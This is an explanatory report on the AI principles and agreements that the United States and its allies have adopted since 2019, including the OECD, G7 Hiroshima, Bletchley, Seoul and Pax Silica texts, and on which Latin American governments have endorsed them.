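# Shared AI safety principles among the United States and its allies, and their extension to Latin America

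## What does a government take on when it endorses AI principles?

Since 2019 the United States and allied governments have tried to agree on common principles for artificial intelligence (AI), which are short statements of how companies and public bodies should build, test and use the technology. Nearly all of these texts are non-binding, so a government that endorses one makes a political commitment but takes on no legal duty and faces no penalty for ignoring it. The effort split in 2026, when the United States gathered signatures, including some from Latin America, for principles that favour adoption and light regulation. Other allies signed texts on testing and controlling frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

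Much of the negotiating happens in standing forums, where Latin American countries are unevenly represented. The G7, made up of seven rich democracies (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy), has no Latin American member. The G20, which consists of nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union, includes Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where 38 mostly wealthy countries compare policies and write shared standards, includes Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. The Organization of American States (OAS) covers nearly the whole hemisphere, including the Caribbean, though Nicaragua left in 2023 and Cuba does not participate. Mexico is the only Latin American country in both the G20 and the OECD. Ecuador, Guatemala and Paraguay belong to neither, and most AI texts are already finished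 when they reach these countries.

### From declaration to law

The OAS's juridical committee has studied how political promises differ from legal duties. In 2016 Brazil's representative at a meeting of foreign-ministry lawyers proposed that the committee study informal agreements between states, and Chile and Peru asked it to include agreements by ministries and provinces. The committee's rapporteur finished the guidelines four years later. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020) defines a political commitment as an agreement without legal force, "intended to establish commitments of an exclusively political or moral nature". International law governs a treaty, by contrast, and the states that join one must carry it out in good faith.

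Several kinds of AI policy text fall on either side of that line. The University of Chile survey *Situación global de las orientaciones y normativas para una IA segura* (Casanueva Ojeda, 2025) lists all six examples below.

| Instrument | Example | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Bletchley Declaration (2023), in which 28 countries and the EU recognised the risks of frontier models | Diplomats, usually around a summit | Nobody in law | Criticism and lost trust |
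| List of principles | UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Experts and member governments of an international organisation | Nobody in law | Criticism, sometimes in a progress review |
| Code of conduct for companies | The G7's Hiroshima code (2023) | Governments | Nobody in law; companies choose whether to follow it | Bad publicity |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI systems | Expert committees in standards bodies | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | No certificate, and perhaps lost customers |
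| Treaty | The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights (2024) | Government negotiators | States that ratify it | Responsibility under international law towards the other parties |
| National law | The EU's AI Act (2024), which applies directly in each member state | Legislators | Companies and public bodies within its reach | Fines, orders and lawsuits |

The order from top to bottom is rough, because a rule can be "hard" in some respects and not others. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes three of these: how strictly a rule obliges, how precise it is, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party. A technical standard can be very precise without binding anyone. The Council of Europe's convention binds the states that ratify it, yet its principles (human dignity, equality, transparency, accountability)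 are about as general as those of an ordinary declaration. A government could therefore find a detailed standard harder to meet than a vague treaty.

A political commitment has no direct legal effect, but Hollis also noted that governments may later write it into a treaty or statute, or use it to interpret an agreement that does bind them. At Chile's suggestion, he added that in most such cases the state has to make a further political decision of its own. So a minister who endorses a list of AI principles does not change domestic law by doing so, though opponents and courts at home may well quote the list back later.

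Governments distinguish treaties from political commitments mainly through wording. Treaty drafters write "shall", call the signatories "parties" and the provisions "articles", and include clauses on entry into force and withdrawal. Drafters of political commitments prefer "should" or "intend", "participants" and "paragraphs". Hollis warned that no single word is decisive and that states apply different tests. Some look at what the signatories intended and others at the text and its context, so two governments can sign the same document and disagree about whether it is a treaty. He recommended that participants in a political commitment state in the text that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations.

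The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, is working on the same problem. In May 2026 its drafting committee agreed on a provisional definition. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported that the definition covers a written agreement which "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee deliberately chose the words "as such", which leave room for indirect consequences, such as the use of a non-binding text to interpret a treaty. It also accepted that such a text may have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

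### Signing what others drafted

A government adheres to a text by formally endorsing it, often without having helped to write it. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), more than 50 experts met four times to scope the OECD AI Principles, an OECD committee turned their work into a draft, and the organisation's Council of member governments adopted it in May 2019. Six non-members signed up at the same meeting, five of them Latin American, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019): Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. The other three were still among the eight non-member adherents that the OECD (2024) counted at the end of 2023.

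A non-member that adheres to the AI principles formally takes on the same commitments as a member. The OECD classes the text as a Recommendation, which is not legally binding but carries an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement" it. (The OECD can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain.) Members have more influence over the text, because they can bargain over wording or hold out for a deletion in the Council, while a non-member mostly chooses whether to accept the result. Argentina, Brazil and Peru have no seat on the Council, which has revised the AI text twice since 2019. Non-members can make their views known in other ways, and the expert group included people from industry, trade unions, academia and civil society as well as officials. Still, a signature alone is weak evidence that a government shaped a text, or even that it cares much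 about every line.

### The appeal of voluntary texts

Governments choose principles partly for speed, since a treaty can take much longer. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU signed on the first day but did not ratify until 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), more than twenty months later, which is enough time for several generations of AI models. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose list runs to at least June 2026, records no ratification by either.

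In September 2025, Uruguay became the first Latin American country to sign the convention. The Council of Europe listed sixteen other signatories at the time, including the United States. Signing a treaty can commit a government to less than it seems to, because no signatory takes on the convention's full obligations until it ratifies the convention and the convention enters into force.

Ratification is politically difficult as well as slow. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while officials can conclude a non-binding text on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the United States told the International Law Commission in 2025 that it values such instruments for their flexibility and their "minimal procedural or other requirements". Lipson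 (1991) gave much the same explanation for informal agreements and added two motives that diplomats mention less: governments can agree quietly, and they can more easily change the terms later or withdraw.

Informal agreements are convenient, but they are less credible than treaties. According to Lipson, states use treaties to make their promises more believable, because a country that signs one openly stakes its reputation on keeping its word. Lipson argues that informal agreements are useful because their status is more ambiguous, but that ambiguity also means they are less binding on a country's reputation, so partners have less reason to rely on them. A government that might change its AI policy after the next election can sign a voluntary text in good conscience, and the other signatories know this.

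In the United States, even non-binding instruments can carry procedural duties. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, the Secretary of State has had to send Congress the text of any non-binding instrument that could reasonably have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The senior members of the two foreign-affairs committees can also demand a text by letter. One did so in April 2025 to obtain the US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people whom the United States had removed, and the State Department then handed over the diplomatic notes. However, there is a large exemption for instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Hollis urged every state in the Americas to keep a registry of its most significant political commitments.

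### Four aims in one vocabulary

Legal form is only half of what a government endorses. The other half is substance, and here negotiators mix four aims.

- Safety means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of human control. The Bletchley Declaration belongs mainly here. So does a passage that the OECD added to its principles in 2024, under which people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.
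- Security means protecting the technology and its supply chains, such as chips, minerals and data centres, from rivals and thieves. It is the central concern of Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains founded in December 2025.
- Ethics and rights covers privacy, non-discrimination, labour rights and a person's ability to challenge a decision that a machine helped to make. UNESCO's recommendation and the Council of Europe's convention put these first.
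- Opportunity means adoption and growth: investment, skills, computing capacity and rules that encourage companies to build and sell.

Two governments can both endorse "secure and trustworthy AI" and have quite different policies in mind, because "secure" can mean different things. The OECD uses it for AI systems that keep working properly under misuse or other adverse conditions, which is closer to safety in the sense above than to the protection of chip supplies.

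The aims can also conflict. Testing a model before release may make it safer but delay its adoption. Export controls protect technology by keeping it from countries that have been promised access. Privacy law limits the data companies can use to train models. The OECD's principles cover some of all four aims, though they include little on supply chains. The OECD asks adherents to treat the principles as complementary and consider them as a whole. This approach helped a broad group of countries to sign, but it does not specify which aim should take priority when two conflict, so each government that signs decides that for itself.

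### Why anyone asks Latin America

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, but endorsement by countries such as Peru and Costa Rica still matters, partly because AI principles also apply to organisations that use these models. The OECD's definition of "AI actors" includes any organisation or individual that deploys or operates a system. It covers a Peruvian hospital that uses a foreign model to sort patients and a tax office that uses one to pick returns for audit. If such a model treats people unfairly, the harm happens in Peru, and Peruvian authorities have to deal with it.

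Latin American governments also decide the terms on which foreign companies sell AI in their markets, and larger powers now compete over those terms. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Casanueva Ojeda read as a bid to spread American AI through exports and establish American hegemony over international AI norms. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a thirteen-point plan with the United Nations as the main channel, probably in reply, according to Casanueva Ojeda. This account of motives is an interpretation, but it would explain why both sides court governments of countries that have no frontier developer. Each new endorsement makes it easier to present a set of principles as an international norm rather than one country's preference.

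How much a government gives up by endorsing AI principles depends on the text. If it has few or no frontier AI developers to supervise, a pledge about how developers should test their models requires little of it. A pledge to regulate lightly could constrain it more, because its legislature may be about to write the laws that the pledge concerns.

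## How did the United States and its allies build common principles before 2025?

Between 2019 and 2024, the United States and its allies adopted broad principles for all AI, then voluntary rules for the companies that build the most advanced models, and finally formed a network of government bodies that test those models. Seven Latin American governments endorsed the broad principles in May 2019, but none belonged to the testing network when it first met in November 2024.

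### The OECD principles and the G20's version

The OECD AI Principles include five principles for anyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations for governments. The principles state that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be explainable and open to challenge, work safely and securely, and have people who are accountable for it. The recommendations cover research funding, data and infrastructure, regulation, training for workers, and international cooperation.

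The first Trump administration supported the OECD's AI principles. Alexander (2019) explained the decision for the Commerce Department in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, writing that the principles fitted the president's executive order on AI and that the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" at the OECD. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, called the agreement "a historic step", according to The Hill.

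Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* lists 42 original adherents, including seven Latin American governments. Chile and Mexico endorsed the principles as OECD members, and the other five did so as non-members.

When the OECD announced the principles, it expected them to influence national law even though they were not legally binding. It pointed to its older privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The AI principles' clearest early influence was on how laws define AI. In November 2023 the OECD redefined an AI system as, roughly, a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions. The EU adopted the new wording in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe adopted it in its convention, as the OECD (2024) noted in its five-year review. So the allies largely agreed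 on what counted as AI, even where they disagreed about how to regulate it.

The OECD revised the principles themselves in May 2024, after the EU had also adhered to them. Besides the passage on overriding or shutting down a harmful system, it added misuse, disinformation and environmental sustainability, and urged governments to make their AI rules interoperable, so that the same tests or documents can serve several countries. The explanation given to people affected by a decision should now include the sources of data, but companies need only provide the explanation "where feasible and useful", a qualifier that wasn't in the 2019 text. This could matter a good deal for large language models, because their developers often can't trace why a model gave a particular answer.

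The G20 took up the OECD principles within weeks of their adoption. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019 and attached a set of AI principles to their statement, with wording drawn from the OECD text. The group "supports" the five principles for AI actors but only "takes note" of the five recommendations to governments (G20, 2019). Diplomats use "takes note" to acknowledge a text without endorsing it. The ministers also described the annex as non-binding. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico took part as G20 members, and Chile attended as a guest because it was hosting the Asia-Pacific economic forum that year.

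The G20 endorsement therefore covered a wider group of countries but was weaker. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, all G20 members, accepted an annex under which AI actors should respect "human rights and democratic values". The phrase probably doesn't constrain any of these governments very much, since they could all support it despite their differences.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted a standing body to turn such principles into research and practical projects. The United States was the last G7 country to agree. The Trump administration had argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reported that officials also feared damage to American technology firms, even though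 the body could not regulate companies and its recommendations would have no legal force. France's digital minister, Cédric O, warned that the United States would help China by staying out.

The United States joined the group in May 2020, after a year of negotiation and a change in its scope. Kratsios said that US negotiators had worked hard to make clear that the group "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". He also said that the United States was joining because of China, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) excerpted an opinion article from that week, in which the administration said the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic. From the start,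 the administration thus wanted democracies to present a common front on AI but didn't want them to make rules together.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in June 2020 with fourteen countries and the EU. Mexico was the only Latin American country among the founders listed in the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The founders set up expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked them to look first at how AI could be used against COVID-19. They based the partnership on the values in the OECD Recommendation on AI and made no new commitments on how governments should regulate.

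Argentina and Brazil joined later, and by 2024 GPAI's *Community* listed both, along with Mexico, among the 29 members. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the combined partnership, made up of all OECD members and all existing GPAI countries. Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica joined through their OECD membership.

Peru had endorsed the principles in 2019 but stayed outside the partnership. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists adherence to the principles as only one of the conditions for joining. A candidate must also show that it actively promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year, and be accepted by consensus of the existing members. Members take part on an equal footing, so Argentina and Brazil have an equal standing in the partnership that they lack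 on the OECD's Council.

### The G7's code for AI companies

The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 made general principles seem inadequate, and in 2023 Japan used its G7 presidency to negotiate something more specific through the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October 2023 the G7's leaders, including President Biden, welcomed a list of eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and a code of conduct for the same organisations that gave more detail under the same eleven headings.

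The most demanding part of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* concerns testing. Under the code, developers should test a system at several points, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The risks to test for include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should then publish reports on each significant release, describing the safety tests and the system's limits. The code also covers sharing information about incidents, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model.

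The code is voluntary and leaves much to companies' judgement. For example, companies should not release systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the code does not define when a risk is substantial. The G7 also let each jurisdiction take its own approach and presented the code as interim guidance ahead of "more enduring" regulation. The G7 needed this flexibility because the EU was then finishing a binding AI law while the United States relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies.

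In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers completed the package. They extended the eleven principles, where relevant, to everyone who uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The G7 (2023) also planned to seek support from more governments and find a way to monitor companies.

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) described it as a voluntary framework for countries "supporting the spirit" of the process and listed 49 participants, including the G7 members and the EU. Five were Latin American: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. Mexico's undersecretary of foreign trade, Alejandro Encinas Nájera, spoke at the launch and promised active participation. Joining required little of these governments, because the process's code of conduct is for developers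 of advanced AI.

Six more countries joined by the end of 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but none was from Latin America. Brazil, the region's largest economy, was still only an observer in March 2026, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

Monitoring of the code took longer to set up. The G7 and the OECD designed a reporting framework through which companies describe how they apply the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested it between July and September 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by CAIDP, a digital-policy group in Washington. The G7 finished the framework that December, and the OECD opened it to all developers in February 2025. Taking part is voluntary, and companies write their own reports.

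### Bletchley and the smaller group on testing

Two days after the G7 leaders' statement, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States and China among the participants. Brazil and Chile were the only ones from Latin America.

The declaration is also non-binding, but it covers a much narrower subject than the OECD principles. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misuse them or lose control of them. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that the developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They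 also welcomed policies to strengthen AI skills and capacity in developing countries, but the declaration provided no funding.

The declaration does not oblige governments to make companies test their models. The signatories accepted that their policies might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" and endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. China, the United States, Brazil and Chile could all agree to these terms.

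A smaller meeting on the second day of the summit dealt with testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, Brazil and Chile did not take part. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute around the time of the summit. British ministers told Parliament that the British institute was the first in the world and would both test models and carry out research.

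By November 2023, two groups had already formed. The larger one agreed that frontier models were dangerous. In the smaller one, the United States and its allies discussed with AI companies how to examine these models.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

The United States also sought support far beyond its allies. On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It calls on states to avoid AI systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law, and to help poorer countries gain access to the technology.

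The Assembly's resolution is a recommendation and creates no legal duty. Members adopted it without a vote, so every Latin American government with a seat accepted it at least passively. This is weaker evidence of support than a signature. Two months later, leaders at the next AI summit said the resolution had "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards" (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

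The convention that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024 is the only treaty among these texts. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations as non-members, along with the United States, Canada, Japan and others. States that ratify it must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people remedies when an AI system violates their rights.

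The hardest argument was over how the treaty should cover private companies. The United States did not want the obligations to apply to them automatically, while many civil-society groups and some European officials wanted full coverage. Under the compromise, the obligations apply to public authorities and to companies that act for them. Each party may choose whether to apply the same obligations to other companies or to address the risks in some other way. Parties can also exempt activities that protect national security.

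The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, in September 2024. None of the five Latin American countries that negotiated it had signed by the end of that year, but European governments were slow to sign too. When Uruguay signed in September 2025, only eleven of the Council of Europe's 46 members had done so.

### Seoul and the network of evaluation institutes

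Britain and South Korea held the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and a set of company commitments, all voluntary.

According to the UK government (2024), the leaders who signed on the first day came from the same ten countries that had joined the testing session at Bletchley, plus the EU. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), this group supported the new public institutes and promised to coordinate their science. No Latin American government was in the group.

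Ministers from a larger group met the next day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 countries and the EU, including the United States, Chile and Mexico. Mexico and New Zealand had joined the list since Bletchley, while Brazil, China and Ireland had dropped off it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the ministers agreed to work on common thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards, and on safety tests that would be compatible across borders. The Korea Economic Institute noted that they also addressed the use of AI in developing chemical weapons.

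Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made separate promises known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. No Latin American firm was among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set out the level of severe risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. This promise was stronger than anything in the governments' texts, but the companies defined the limits themselves.

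In November 2024 the United States brought the public institutes together in San Francisco for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since changed its name. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They planned to cooperate on research, testing methods and guidance, and to help countries with less technical capacity take part. Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested one of Meta's Llama models together as a trial.

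The network makes no rules and cannot order a company to hand over a model. Membership is still useful because members' experts compare test methods directly and help decide what a good test looks like. Kenya's membership suggests that a country did not need great wealth or a frontier developer to join, although Kenya had also attended both summits. Chile had attended both too but was not a founding member.

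### Latin American participation up to the end of 2024

The table leaves out the UN resolution, which all Latin American governments accepted in the same way.

| Text or body | Main subject | Legal force | Latin American participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, original adherents (2019) | All AI | Non-binding | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | All AI | Non-binding | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico; Chile as a guest |
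| GPAI (2020; merged 2024) | Research and projects on all AI | Membership body without rule-making power | Mexico as founder; Argentina and Brazil later; Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica from July 2024 |
| Hiroshima Friends Group (2024) | Support for the G7's texts on advanced AI | Non-binding | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify | Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay negotiated; none had signed |
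| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Safety of frontier models | Non-binding | Brazil, Chile |
| Seoul leaders' declaration and statement of intent (2024) | AI safety and its science | Non-binding | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Risk thresholds and testing | Non-binding | Chile, Mexico |
| Network of evaluation institutes (2024) | Joint testing and research | Voluntary cooperation | None |

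Fewer Latin American countries took part as the texts focused more on frontier safety. Only Brazil, Chile and Mexico endorsed any of the summit texts, and only Chile endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Argentina, Colombia and Costa Rica supported the Hiroshima process, which deals with many of the same dangers, but they did so through a group that asks member governments mainly for political support. Peru took part in 2019, and after that only as a negotiator of the European convention.

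These lists don't show why a government is missing. Host governments invited the participants to the summits, so the absence of Colombia or Peru from Bletchley is not evidence that either refused to sign. Brazil's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement is more notable because it had been at Bletchley, but the list doesn't show whether Brazil objected or sent nobody. Only eight Latin American countries appear in the table. Most of the region, including Ecuador, Guatemala and Paraguay, is missing, so "Latin American support" for these texts meant support from a fairly small group of mostly larger or richer countries.

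### What the allies had settled by the end of 2024

By then the United States and its allies had agreed on much more specific principles than they had in 2019. They shared a definition of an AI system and a list of values. They agreed that frontier models carry special risks, some possibly catastrophic, and that developers should test these models before release and publish information about the results. They also accepted that governments need their own technical experts so that they don't have to rely on what companies tell them.

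The United States and its allies had not agreed on how much risk is too much. The ministers in Seoul had promised to work on thresholds, but governments had set no common ones by the end of 2024, and each company wrote its own. Governments also had not settled who should make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The G7's code recommends independent outside testing but gives no outside tester the power to stop a release.

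Cooperation on testing also had gaps. The institutes could share methods, but the allies had no mutual recognition agreement, in which countries accept each other's test results as proof that a model meets their own rules. Such an agreement would have been premature because most allies had no rules against which to test a model. Countries outside the network had no assured access to its findings, even though companies would sell the same models there.

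The allies had also avoided saying whether safety or innovation mattered more. The Bletchley Declaration included both, and in Seoul the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". As with the OECD's principles, a government could therefore shift most of its emphasis from one goal to another and still claim to respect the text. The United States was especially free to do so because it had not ratified the only AI treaty it had signed.

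## What has the United States asked other governments to agree to since 2025?

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, the United States shifted its emphasis from AI safety to growth. It refused to sign the next AI summit's statement, and in 2026 it collected signatures for its own texts. Two of them cover how governments should regulate AI: the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 governments signed in June, and the Carolina Principles, which G20 ministers endorsed in September. Neither calls for governments to have frontier models tested before release, although Trump had ordered a voluntary testing system in the United States shortly before.

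### Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, France hosted the summit that followed Bletchley and Seoul. About sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed the Paris summit's statement, which called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and also covered energy use, jobs and the concentration of the AI market. The United States and Britain declined to endorse it. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

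The best public guide to the American reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and complained that European digital and privacy rules burdened American companies. He also wanted AI to stay free of "ideological bias" and warned governments against building on technology from authoritarian states. Vance did not go through the statement, so the passages the United States could not accept can only be inferred.

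A year later the United States did endorse a summit text, the New Delhi declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. China and Britain also endorsed the declaration, which is voluntary and mainly about wider access to AI, skills and economic growth. The US endorsement probably reflected a change in the summits more than a change in the US position. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

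The United States also used the summit to recruit for its own project, Pax Silica. Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India signed the declaration on the sidelines with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, present.

### Pax Silica

Helberg had launched Pax Silica two months earlier. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists seven governments that signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

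The founding Pax Silica Declaration is mainly about the AI supply chain. Its signatories encourage partnerships along all of it, from minerals refining and energy to chips, data networks and "frontier foundation models". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity. They also see a need to cooperate when they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. The declaration doesn't name China, but Western governments routinely blame Chinese industrial policy for such dependencies, dumping and overcapacity.

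In exchange, the signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. This access is presumably the main attraction for a country that makes neither chips nor frontier models. However, the signatories promise only to try, and the declaration does not define a trusted partner or explain how a government could lose that status.

The declaration barely addresses safety. The signatories call "trustworthy systems" essential to their security and prosperity, but do not say what makes a system trustworthy and make no commitments on testing, accidents or loss of control.

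#### How many governments have signed?

Published counts of participating governments differ, partly because reporters mixed up two texts signed at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Some governments joined the grouping by signing its founding declaration, while a larger number signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which did not require membership. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported 24 members and 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) also gives 35 "countries and regions" for the statement. The State Department released the full list the day after the signing, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

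Estonia, for example, is among the 35 but not the 24. In *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the country had become an observer in Pax Silica and had signed its "Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", which is the AI Opportunity Statement under another name.

Counting the members by name confirms the figure of 24. The seven founders, India and six others (Finland, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates) had joined before the summit. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists ten more that joined in June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed for the EU as a whole, so Germany,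 Greece and the Netherlands are covered both individually and through the EU.

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two figures agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

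On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security was signed, ten Pax Silica members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a retreat in San Francisco. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories as all seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, but by early December there was no public sign that they had.

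The ten governments agreed on two kinds of asset to protect: sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Technology is sensitive if its theft or transfer could give a hostile state a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. This covers software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity as well as finished goods. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The governments also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules against unwanted access or control.

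The declaration proposes five working groups, and the State Department's account of them uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most governments would write AI:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of SI in the main sectors of the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- SI security and resilience

The last group could take up dangerous model behaviour, but the declaration's two categories concern theft, disruption and hostile control by outsiders, so the group seems more likely to work on those.

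The declaration is more specific than the founding text, but it does not settle how governments will pay for the work. In March 2026, the State Department announced that it intended to work with Congress to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times, a little-known outlet that follows federal agencies, reviewed public spending records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) but could not establish how much of this money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

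In August the State Department invited bids for an AI system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, offering up to $50 million. Bidders had eight days to apply, and the public listing showed estimated funding of $0. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner, though it noted that its search could have missed one.

China's government has attacked the project for forming a bloc. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain. Critics quoted by Bean find the project non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Their omission is odd for a grouping built on trusted supply chains, since both countries share a border and a trade agreement with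 the United States. Bean still thinks the grouping is well placed for its task.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

The AI Opportunity Statement, officially Pax Silica's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is about a page long and has a preamble, three priorities and a closing paragraph.

In the preamble, the signatories declare that the future of AI should rest on "trusted collaboration, economic security, innovation, and fair competition" and "express [their] desire" to pursue an approach that promotes entrepreneurship. This is weak language even for a political commitment, and the later verbs ("aim", "plan", "explore", "endeavor") are no stronger.

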